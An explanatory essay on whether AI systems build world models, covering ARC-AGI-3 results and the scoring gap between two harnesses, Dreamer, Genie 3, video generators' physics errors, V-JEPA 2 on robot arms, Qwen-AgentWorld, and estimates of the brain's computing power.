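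ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra played tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, in a special test that let the model write and run programs. Astra began with a program that found routes through the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols move. Another program checked predictions against what happened in the game. Together, the programs amounted to a world model of the game.

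The score depends on the number of moves as well as on winning. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a typical successful person needed by the number the system needed, and squares the result. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 in a five-level game. A system that finishes the first three levels in twice the human number of moves, then gets stuck, scores ¼ × 6/15, or 10%. One that finishes all five levels in five times the human number scores only 4%, so a system with a very low score may still have some ability.

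The claim that humans solve 100% of the games depends on how ARC Prize selected them. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two completed every level. The human baseline for a level comes only from people who finished it. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

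### From 0.5% to 100%

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose slowly at first. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition scored 20% and that the best result was still around 34% in early 2024, although companies had scaled up their language models more than 10,000-fold in that time. A preview of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, then reached 75.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Several models now score 98.5%.

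The harder tests fell much faster, as ARC Prize's *Results* and its other reports show.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
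| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2, harness not stated | 100.00% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and it determines how much of the past the model can see. The GPT-6 entry in ARC Prize's list of results is 99.95%, so the list probably includes scores from the Provider Adapter harness. That would make the list's latest figures hard to compare with those from July. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort because time was short (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

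The early failures came from poor world-modelling. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 games played by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one common failure, a model correctly identified what an action did but built it into a wrong account of how the game worked.

Some recent models are still far better at the puzzles than at the games. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A model can evidently be good at inferring a rule from finished examples without being good at finding one by experiment.

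### Size and reasoning time

Larger training runs alone can't explain the gains. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the latest LLMs as of March 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they had to answer without reasoning first. A large model may still be necessary. The paper argues that reasoning works only in subjects that the underlying model already knows well and in which a computer can check the answers during training.

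Using 172 times as much computation at answer time raised the o3 preview's ARC-AGI-1 score from 75.7% to 87.5%, roughly halving its errors. The effect was less regular for GPT-6 Astra. In the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with no reasoning effort, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run also cost the least, perhaps because working out a game sooner reduces wasted moves.

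### Practice on similar puzzles

Reinforcement learning needs tasks whose answers can be checked, as grid puzzles' easily can. A company could ask a model to invent puzzles and solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train on the reasoning behind them. After millions of puzzles, little in the hidden test would be new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* states that ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two ARC-AGI tests, deliberately or not.

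Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the test's own colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. This is good evidence that Gemini's training included ARC puzzles. It is weaker evidence about why Gemini scored well, because the public puzzles had been online for years and a model could have learned the colours without intensive training on them.

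ARC Prize designed the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones, which makes this kind of practice less useful, though it may still help. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. ARC Prize credits the model's score to better logical reasoning, and Anthropic hasn't explained it. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 did about as well as two other leading models, and its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, but the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

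People who take the test have had practice too. They may have played hundreds of video games, and they have spent decades moving objects around. ARC-AGI-3 counts experience only from the first move of each game, while Chollet's definition also counts everything relevant that came before. A model could therefore need half as many moves as a person and still be the less efficient learner by his definition.

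*PotARCin* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether a system that produces the right grid on ARC-AGI-1 has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related applications. Someone who understands "keep the largest shape" can also spot a mistake in another person's answer or make up a new example. A system that could only produce the output grid would have learned something narrower.

### One model, two harnesses

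GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% in July puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten much longer video games. The company found that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, or about 42 frames of 4,096 cells at one character per cell.

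OpenAI wrote a harness that kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra on hidden games with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that the Standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. The table gives Astra's score and the total cost of each run, to the nearest thousand dollars.

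| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The better harness cost less at every level of effort and didn't use more compute. When Astra solved a game at the same effort level with both harnesses, the better one used 49% fewer tokens and took little more than a quarter of the time. Across the 55 games in this hidden set, the best Standard run cost about $475 per game and the best Provider Adapter run about $342. Both cost far more than the human testers, who received about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

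The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. It also criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large and can't be explained by the harness.

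Software can also raise a score by supplying knowledge about the test. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around Opus 4.6 using a few of the public games. On a variant of one game, it raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another game the score stayed at 0.0%. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out such harnesses but accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. The Provider Adapter harness seems acceptable by this standard, because keeping and summarising reasoning would help with almost any long task.

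OpenAI argues that such settings match how people really use its models. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because it thinks a future AGI should manage without special help. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The Standard score is useful for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can learn. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly, even if they could understand the game.

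This result also bears on Byrnes's argument that a network with fixed weights can't keep learning. Within a game, Astra learned new rules and built on them while its weights stayed the same. But the games are short, with a median attempt of 7.4 minutes among human testers, and Byrnes is concerned with subjects that take people weeks or years to master.

### Small networks built for the puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model of 2025 has 7 million parameters, about a fifth as many as GraphCast. It runs one network repeatedly, revising a draft answer each time. Its paper won first prize in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports that a small transformer matches the Tiny Recursive Model's score. He trained it from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, including the examples from the test puzzles but not the answers to those puzzles. Training took an hour and a half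 on one consumer graphics card.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters that took a little over four hours to train and test on a single chip. Its score on the public puzzles is about the same as the o3 preview's score on hidden ones. The researchers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the network and trained it on altered copies of the examples.

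Some success is possible without neural networks. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, in the spirit of Solomonoff's predictor. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition scored 24% on hidden puzzles for $0.20 each. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that in December 2025 the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles, for just under $8 each, by running its own software around OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

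These systems show that a suitable method can replace a great deal of size and data on a narrow test. But their scores drop sharply on harder puzzles. Cognizant's network fell from 76% on ARC-AGI-1 to about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, and Vakde's from 44% to 7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell only from 97.5% to 92.5%. The smaller systems also owe part of their efficiency to people who understood the puzzles and built that understanding in. Under Chollet's definition, this knowledge is a prior, and Sutton would expect it to matter less as computers improve.

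### How far the results generalise

These results are most useful to those who think capable systems contain world models. ARC Prize writes that Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", with short rules for how objects interact. It had expected AI systems to keep needing many more moves than people, even when they won. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that this is effectively human parity on the test.

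This is strong evidence against the claim that trained systems can only repeat or blend what they have seen. Someone who thinks a learning algorithm is missing can still reply that companies needed enormous amounts of data and training to get this far, while the games call for only minutes of learning. Those who think computing power is missing can point out that every top score belongs to a large, expensive model. But the harness comparison doesn't support their view, since better memory helped more than extra reasoning and cost less.

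*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may define general intelligence so narrowly that the tests measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. For a similar reason, ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Their programmers also made sure that players can find out everything they need to know by pressing a few keys. There is no such guarantee on a hospital ward or a sailing boat, where mistakes also can't simply be undone.

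## How systems built to model the physical world perform

Researchers have also built systems to predict physical surroundings, which are much less orderly than a grid game. Zhu explains that some of these systems predict future observations, such as the next video frame, while others predict a representation, the list of numbers into which a network converts an image. An agent can use either kind to compare plans only if the model takes actions into account.

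### Dreamer: practice inside a learned model

Dreamer is a series of agents, developed largely at Google DeepMind, that practise inside their own predictions. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced the third version, which learns in a cycle:

1. The agent acts in a game or a simulated robot's surroundings and stores what happens.
2. A network called the encoder converts each image into a representation.
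3. The world model learns to predict the next representation from earlier representations and actions, before it receives the next image. It also learns to predict the reward.
4. Starting from a stored moment, a network called the actor chooses actions, and the world model predicts their results for 16 steps without using the game itself.
5. Another network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would come after those 16 steps. The actor learns to prefer actions with better predicted outcomes.

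The critic is important because many rewards are more than 16 steps away, and Dreamer's world model predicts only that far ahead. Dreamer discounts rewards by 0.3% per step, so a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for about 5% of its value.

Dreamer 3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, mazes and simulated robots, using the same settings for every task. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human recordings or a planned series of lessons. Larger versions needed less interaction to learn a task, so computing power replaced some of the experience.

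Dreamer 3's learning algorithm is quite general, since nobody had to adjust it for each subject, but the models it produces are narrow. Each model is accurate for the environment in which the agent practised, and the agent has to learn by trial and error again in a new environment.

### Minecraft from recordings

Trial and error is risky for a half-trained robot. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore trained a new version, Dreamer 4, to play Minecraft entirely from recordings. The recordings contained 2,541 hours of video of people playing, along with their mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video, then learned to imitate the players, and finally practised inside its own predictions.

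An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to get a diamond in Minecraft. Dreamer 4 played for an hour in each of 1,000 randomly generated worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and the harder iron pickaxe in 29%, but it found diamonds in only 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model that handles text and images, learned by imitation alone and made an iron pickaxe in 11%. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent rarely got beyond making sticks, although it had learned from about 100 times as much video as Dreamer 4.

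The researchers defined 20 smaller tasks and gave Dreamer 4 a fixed sequence of them to follow, so the agent didn't work out the steps to a diamond itself.

A person also tested the world model separately by playing inside its predictions, and completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In Oasis, the best earlier model, the player completed five. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, large structures soon appeared that nobody had built. Oasis had learned what Minecraft scenes tend to look like, but it couldn't reliably predict what happens when someone places a block.

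Two features of Dreamer 4's design make such mistakes less likely. The world model's predictions can't depend on the agent's current task; otherwise, it might predict a diamond whenever the agent was looking for one. The researchers also trained the world model on an ordinary sample of play. They gave extra recordings of success only to the actor, because a world model trained on them would have predicted success too often.

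Dreamer 4 uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so it keeps no record of a house that the player left a minute ago. Items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

Another experiment tested how much data on players' actions the model needs. Hafner and colleagues gave it all of the video but only 100 hours of recorded actions. On a scale where 0% is a model trained without actions and 100% is one trained with all of them, its predictions scored 85% by one measure of image accuracy and 100% by another. They then provided actions only for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape. The model still scored 76% and 80% in two very different regions, the Nether and the End, for which it had only video, so what it had learned about the controls carried over to new places. But it also needed footage of those places, since a model trained without any video of the Nether predicted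 scenes there poorly.

### Genie 3

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released to a small group of testers in August 2025, covers a much wider range of scenes. A user types a description and can then move around the resulting world. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) explains that Genie 3 builds each frame from the previous frames and the user's last action, without an explicit three-dimensional model. If the user turns away from a house and back, the house is still there only because the earlier frames influence the new one.

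In *Genie 3*, Ball and Spencer (2025) report that the model produces 24 frames per second and stays consistent for minutes. According to PC Gamer, its memory of the user's actions lasts only one minute. Google DeepMind acknowledges in *Create your own worlds* that sessions can last a few minutes but not hours, and that Genie 3 can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. The Decoder adds that it can't yet reliably simulate several agents at once.

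Genie 3's most important limit is the range of actions it accepts. Hafner and colleagues couldn't include it in their Minecraft comparison because it accepts only camera movements and a single "interact" button. Users can also type in events, but Google DeepMind (2025) notes that the agent doesn't necessarily perform these itself. Genie 3 covers far more scenes than Dreamer 4 but far fewer actions, so users have few ways to test whether it would predict the results of other actions correctly.

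World Labs, a company that makes similar systems, sees this weakness in both Genie 3 and its own video model. Transformer quotes the company as saying that the models show only "what a viewer would see, not what is". A generated city may look flawless from above, but it falls apart when someone tries to drive through it.

### A ball at an unfamiliar speed

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether video generators can learn physical laws from video alone. The scenes were two-dimensional simulations, so the correct motion was known exactly. In the simplest scene, a ball moved sideways at a constant speed. The generator received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and had to produce the rest of a 32-frame video.

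After training on 3 million videos, a video generator with 310 million parameters had an average error of 0.012 in a ball's speed, close to the 0.010 error from measuring speeds in the videos. When the ball's speed or size was outside the training range, the generator's error rose to 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data didn't reliably help. A smaller generator's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. Using a larger generator, with 456 million parameters, didn't help either.

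Other experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest why. They trained a generator only on videos of slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast balls (3.75 to 4.0). When given a ball moving at a medium speed, the generator tended to slow it down or speed it up to match the training videos. When the gap between the slow and fast training speeds was narrower, it usually kept the ball at the correct speed.

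They also trained a generator on red balls and blue squares. When they then showed it a blue ball, the ball turned into a square, and a red square turned into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 tests. They concluded that the generators copy the nearest training example, and that colour matters most in determining which is nearest, followed by size, speed and shape. The lookup table of falling balls works in a similar way.

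The learning method seems to be at fault here, rather than the data. "The ball keeps its speed" is a simpler rule than one that treats slow, medium and fast balls differently, so a perfect learner that prefers short programs should have found it in the same videos. The result is good evidence that a better learning algorithm is needed, especially because larger networks made no difference.

Scale did help with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues put four of eight types of object, such as jars, bars and balls, in each scene, giving 70 possible combinations. They trained generators on some combinations and asked people to judge videos of ten others.

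| Parameters | Combinations in training | Training videos | Physically implausible videos of new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 600,000 | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 24% |

The number of videos rose along with the number of combinations, so the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects. Kang and colleagues think variety matters more, and recommend that companies increase the variety of the video they collect, not just the amount.

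One could object, as with the studies of taxi routes and orbits, that these networks were small and learned from only one kind of data. A commercial generator has probably processed videos of balls at almost every ordinary speed, so it would seldom encounter a speed outside its training range. Kang and colleagues reply that real scenes vary in too many ways for training data to cover them all. Suppose a robot's view depends on ten independent factors, such as lighting, camera angle and the speed of an object, and each is within the range covered in training 90% of the time. All ten are within that range in only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of scenes.

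### Looking right and being right

Newer generators produce much more convincing videos. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) credits Google's Veo 3 with depicting gravity and momentum correctly when a user asks for a basketball bouncing down stairs. But the prompt already describes what the ball should do. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same problem with a falling apple, which the generator may show falling only because the prompt mentions a fall. A better test would have the generator continue from a picture of the ball in mid-air, with no description of what happens next.

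The scoring can also be too lenient. *WorldModelBench* (2025) checks videos against five physical requirements, including that objects don't float or pass through each other, and gives one point for each requirement met. This catches obvious mistakes but not errors of degree. A ball dropped from 5 metres should land after 1.01 seconds. If a generated ball took 1.2 seconds, many viewers wouldn't notice and the video would probably get its point for gravity. But gravity in the video would be 29% too weak, and a robot that relied on the video's timing to catch a real ball would close its hand almost a fifth of a second too late.

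The survey *World Models* concludes that current generators have learned patterns in physical behaviour, such as that objects usually fall, but don't enforce physical laws. It suggests combining them with conventional physics simulators or giving them explicit three-dimensional scenes. The survey leaves open whether recorded video is enough or whether a system must also interact with the world. Kang and colleagues' results show that good performance on familiar scenes can't settle that question.

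### LeCun's case against predicting pixels

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks systems shouldn't predict every pixel. In 2022, he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a representation of the missing part of a scene instead of the image. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, explains that the path of a moving object is often predictable, but the exact position of every leaf on a tree isn't. A network that has to produce pixels must try to predict the leaves too.

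A network trained to predict every pixel of a video can waste much of its training on unimportant detail. Suppose a frame of 256 by 256 pixels shows a ball 20 pixels wide in front of a hedge that fills half the picture. The ball covers about 314 pixels and the hedge about 32,800. Suppose also that each pixel's error is the squared difference between its predicted and actual brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the network puts the ball in completely the wrong place, it gets at most 628 pixels wrong, those where the ball should be and those where it shouldn't, which adds at most 628 to the total error. If the leaves' error averages only 0.05 per pixel, they add about 1,640. Training would then put more weight on the leaves, although a person would want to predict the ball.

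Knowing in advance which details are irrelevant is harder. A hairline crack can look like an unimportant pattern on a cup, but it matters when someone fills the cup with hot water. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that a model of this kind is limited by the information its representation keeps.

A JEPA's representation can be larger than the image it represents. V-JEPA 2 represents a frame of 256 by 256 pixels with about 360,000 numbers, while the frame itself contains about 197,000, one for each of three colours in every pixel. The advantage of a JEPA is that the network can leave out what it can't predict.

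### Preventing a constant output

Predicting representations creates a new problem, which researchers call "collapse". If the encoder converts every video into the same list of numbers, the prediction is always correct, but the network has learned nothing. Dreamer 3 is less likely to collapse because it must also reconstruct the original image from its representation, which it couldn't do from a list that never changes. A JEPA can't use this solution without going back to reconstructing pixels.

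V-JEPA 2 uses two encoders instead:

1. The researchers cut a video into small blocks and hide some of them.
2. The main encoder converts the visible blocks into representations.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses these to predict the representations of the hidden blocks.
4. The other encoder processes the complete video and supplies the correct answers.
5. Training adjusts the main encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between prediction and answer.

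Training never adjusts the other encoder directly. Its weights are a slowly moving average of the main encoder's weights from earlier steps. The network can therefore reduce its error at a given step only by improving its predictions, not by making the answers easier. Both encoders could still end up producing a constant output, which would give zero error, so the method discourages this collapse but doesn't rule it out.

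### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, with no record of actions. Its encoder has about a billion parameters. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video paired with records of the arm's movements. This version, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts how the scene will change if the arm moves in a given way.

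To use it, the researchers provide a photograph of the desired result. The program tries many possible movements in the model and finds those whose predicted representation is closest to that of the photograph. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again. The researchers tried this with cups and boxes in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a program that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. The table gives the average success rates over 20 attempts at each task.

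| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

The researchers also adapted Cosmos, a video generator that Nvidia had trained on 20 million hours of footage. In their laboratory test, Cosmos never grasped the cup or moved an object to a new place. It took four minutes to plan each movement, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many possible movements. At that speed, Cosmos would have needed more than an hour to move one object. The result supports LeCun's claim that predicting images wastes computation, but it is only one comparison, run by developers of the winning method. A faster computer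 would have let Cosmos evaluate more movements in the same time.

V-JEPA 2-AC is still far from a general model of the physical world. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked, because the model can't always predict which way the arm will move when its base is out of view. To pick up an object and put it elsewhere, the model needed two extra photographs of intermediate stages. As it plans further ahead, prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. The objects were new to the robot, but the million hours of internet video used to train the model almost certainly included many cups and boxes.

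The results are mixed on whether models need experiments. V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 got most of their knowledge from video and needed fairly few recorded actions. But the videos included the results of many human interventions, and the recorded actions may have been enough only to connect this knowledge to a particular robot arm or keyboard.

A shortage of video can't fully explain the remaining failures. A million hours of video is about 12 times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake, and most 16-year-olds can pick up a box. Teenagers may have had better data, because they have spent their waking hours controlling their own bodies, with a sense of touch. They may also have a better learning algorithm.

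### Predicting what a computer will do

World models can cover software as well as physical objects. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a language model that predicts how a computer will respond to an agent's actions. This single model covers seven environments: command terminals, programming projects, external software tools, web search, web browsers, Android phones and desktop systems. For screens, it predicts a text description of the buttons and menus rather than pixels.

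The model trained on more than 10 million recorded sessions in three stages. It first learned how actions change each environment, then learned to reason before making a prediction. In the third stage, reinforcement learning rewarded more accurate predictions. In one example, the model predicts that a program will run out of memory while converting a table, which requires working out how large the table will become. For instance, if a column has a million rows and 50,000 different values, giving each value its own yes-or-no column creates 50 billion cells.

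An agent can practise inside the Qwen team's model, as Dreamer does inside its own. It could also practise on real computers, but the team can tell the model to produce unusual problems, such as incomplete search results, more often than they would normally occur. The team reports that agents improved more with this simulated practice than with practice in real environments alone. It also reports that the model predicts better than leading general-purpose LLMs on a test the team designed.

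Here too, a model's output can look plausible without being accurate. If an agent opens a file whose contents the model has never received, the model can only make them up. Invented contents may be good enough for practice, because the agent has to learn to deal with whatever a file contains, but they would be useless to an agent that needed to know what was in that particular file.

Of these systems, Qwen-AgentWorld has perhaps the widest range of actions. But people designed all seven of its environments and described them extensively in text, and researchers can run them as often as they like to get more data. Kitchens and hospital wards are not described as thoroughly, and researchers can't rerun them at will.

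### AMI Labs, World Labs and Odyssey

Investors have put large sums into companies that hope to build better models of the physical world. According to the publication Transformer, LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised more than $1 billion with no plans to earn revenue. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded, raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and Odyssey raised $310 million at one of $1.45 billion. Alexandre LeBrun, the head of AMI Labs, predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

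AMI Labs wants to build models that predict the results of actions in general, not only physical ones. Such a model could, in principle, help someone plan how to enter a new market as well as how to move a cup. World Labs focuses on what Li calls spatial intelligence, which includes how objects occupy three-dimensional space, affect each other and change over time.

Both companies believe training ever larger LLMs isn't enough, which puts them close to researchers who think a learning algorithm is missing. But Odyssey's head, Oliver Cameron, describes today's general-purpose world models as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". This comparison implies that the methods may already be adequate but need much more scaling, as GPT-2's did.

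Suitable data for world models is harder to find than text. Transformer reports that the ideal would be first-person video of everyday tasks, and that some start-ups pay people to wear cameras on their heads while they cook or do laundry. World models may also need more computing power than the industry has planned for. *Goldman tackles AI's missing link* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the opinion of analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs that forecasts of demand for chips and data centres don't yet take into account the possible market for world models.

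So these companies are betting on new methods, more data and more computing power at once, and success wouldn't show which of the three had been missing. Cameron's comparison also assumes that world models will improve with scale as much as language models did, and the evidence is mixed. Assran and colleagues expanded their collection from 2 million to 22 million videos, which raised average accuracy by one percentage point on six tests of recognising actions and objects. The extra videos, a larger network, longer training and more detailed footage together raised accuracy from 84.2% to 88.2%, removing about a quarter of the errors. Kang and colleagues found a much larger gain from new combinations of objects and none from more videos of the same simple motion. If those results hold for real video, the head-mounted cameras will be most useful when they record kitchens that differ from one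 another.

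## How much hardware the brain implies, and how much of AI progress came from better algorithms

The brain can model unfamiliar parts of reality, so its computing power is some evidence of how much hardware that ability requires. If companies already have more computing power than the brain, a shortage of hardware can't fully explain why machines lack the ability. The history of language models provides separate evidence of how much AI progress can come from better algorithms.

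### Four ways to estimate the brain's computing power

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any mental task the brain can do. He did the work for the foundation Open Philanthropy, consulting more than 30 experts and considering four methods.

Carlsmith puts the most trust in an estimate based on the number of signals between brain cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, and each cell fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times per second, so the connections together carry 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks this range plausibly covers learning too, but he is less sure of that.

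Another method estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from a task that computers can already do. A network that labels photographs uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ per second at ten images a second, which is about as fast as people recognise them. If a network as good as a person needed 100 times as much, and this task occupied 1% of the visual cortex, or between 0.01% and 0.1% of the whole brain, the brain's total would be 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Carlsmith calls his inputs to this estimate "very made-up". Scaling up from the retina gives 10¹² to 10²⁰, depending on whether the starting point is Moravec's old estimate or recent networks that predict the retina's output.

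The remaining methods are less direct. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so an ideal computer of the usual kind, running on the brain's 20 watts, could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. The brain might avoid this limit by working differently, but several experts were confident that it does far less. The last method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. One estimate gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷, but Carlsmith hasn't checked it.

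Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10%. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough but not how few a better design would need, so these figures are not minimums. He also warns that neuroscientists have no consensus, and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low estimates.

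### A lifetime of calculation

A person who is almost 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that person's brain has done 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times as much. The table repeats the comparison for other estimates of the brain's computing speed.

| Brain, FLOP per second | Brain, FLOP in 10⁹ seconds | Largest training run relative to the brain |
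|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times as much |
| 5 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ | equal |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | one 2,000th as much |

The training run exceeds the brain's total throughout Carlsmith's preferred range, though only narrowly at the top. For estimates above 5 × 10¹⁷, the brain's total is larger. Existing hardware is therefore probably enough for a learner as efficient as the brain, but nobody has established this.

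Multiplying an estimate by the length of a lifetime also assumes that the estimate covers learning. The signal-counting method is meant to include learning, but the photograph method covers only running a trained network, and training takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of a network that uses 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify an image and took a billion times as much to train.

A FLOP count also leaves out memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store all the connection strengths in his brain simulation. He didn't have that much, so his program recomputed the wiring at every step. Memory is a bigger problem for the single consumer graphics card that Byrnes guesses would be enough than it is for a data centre.

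### Should evolution's search count?

In this comparison, the brain already has a learning algorithm that evolution found. One could object that a company starting without this algorithm has to match the computation used in evolution's search, in addition to that used in one lifetime of learning.

That search was enormous. About 100 billion people have ever been born. If each had lived for 10⁹ seconds, which is probably longer than the average, their brains would have done 10³⁵ FLOP, not counting any other animals. That is 200 million times as much as the largest training run.

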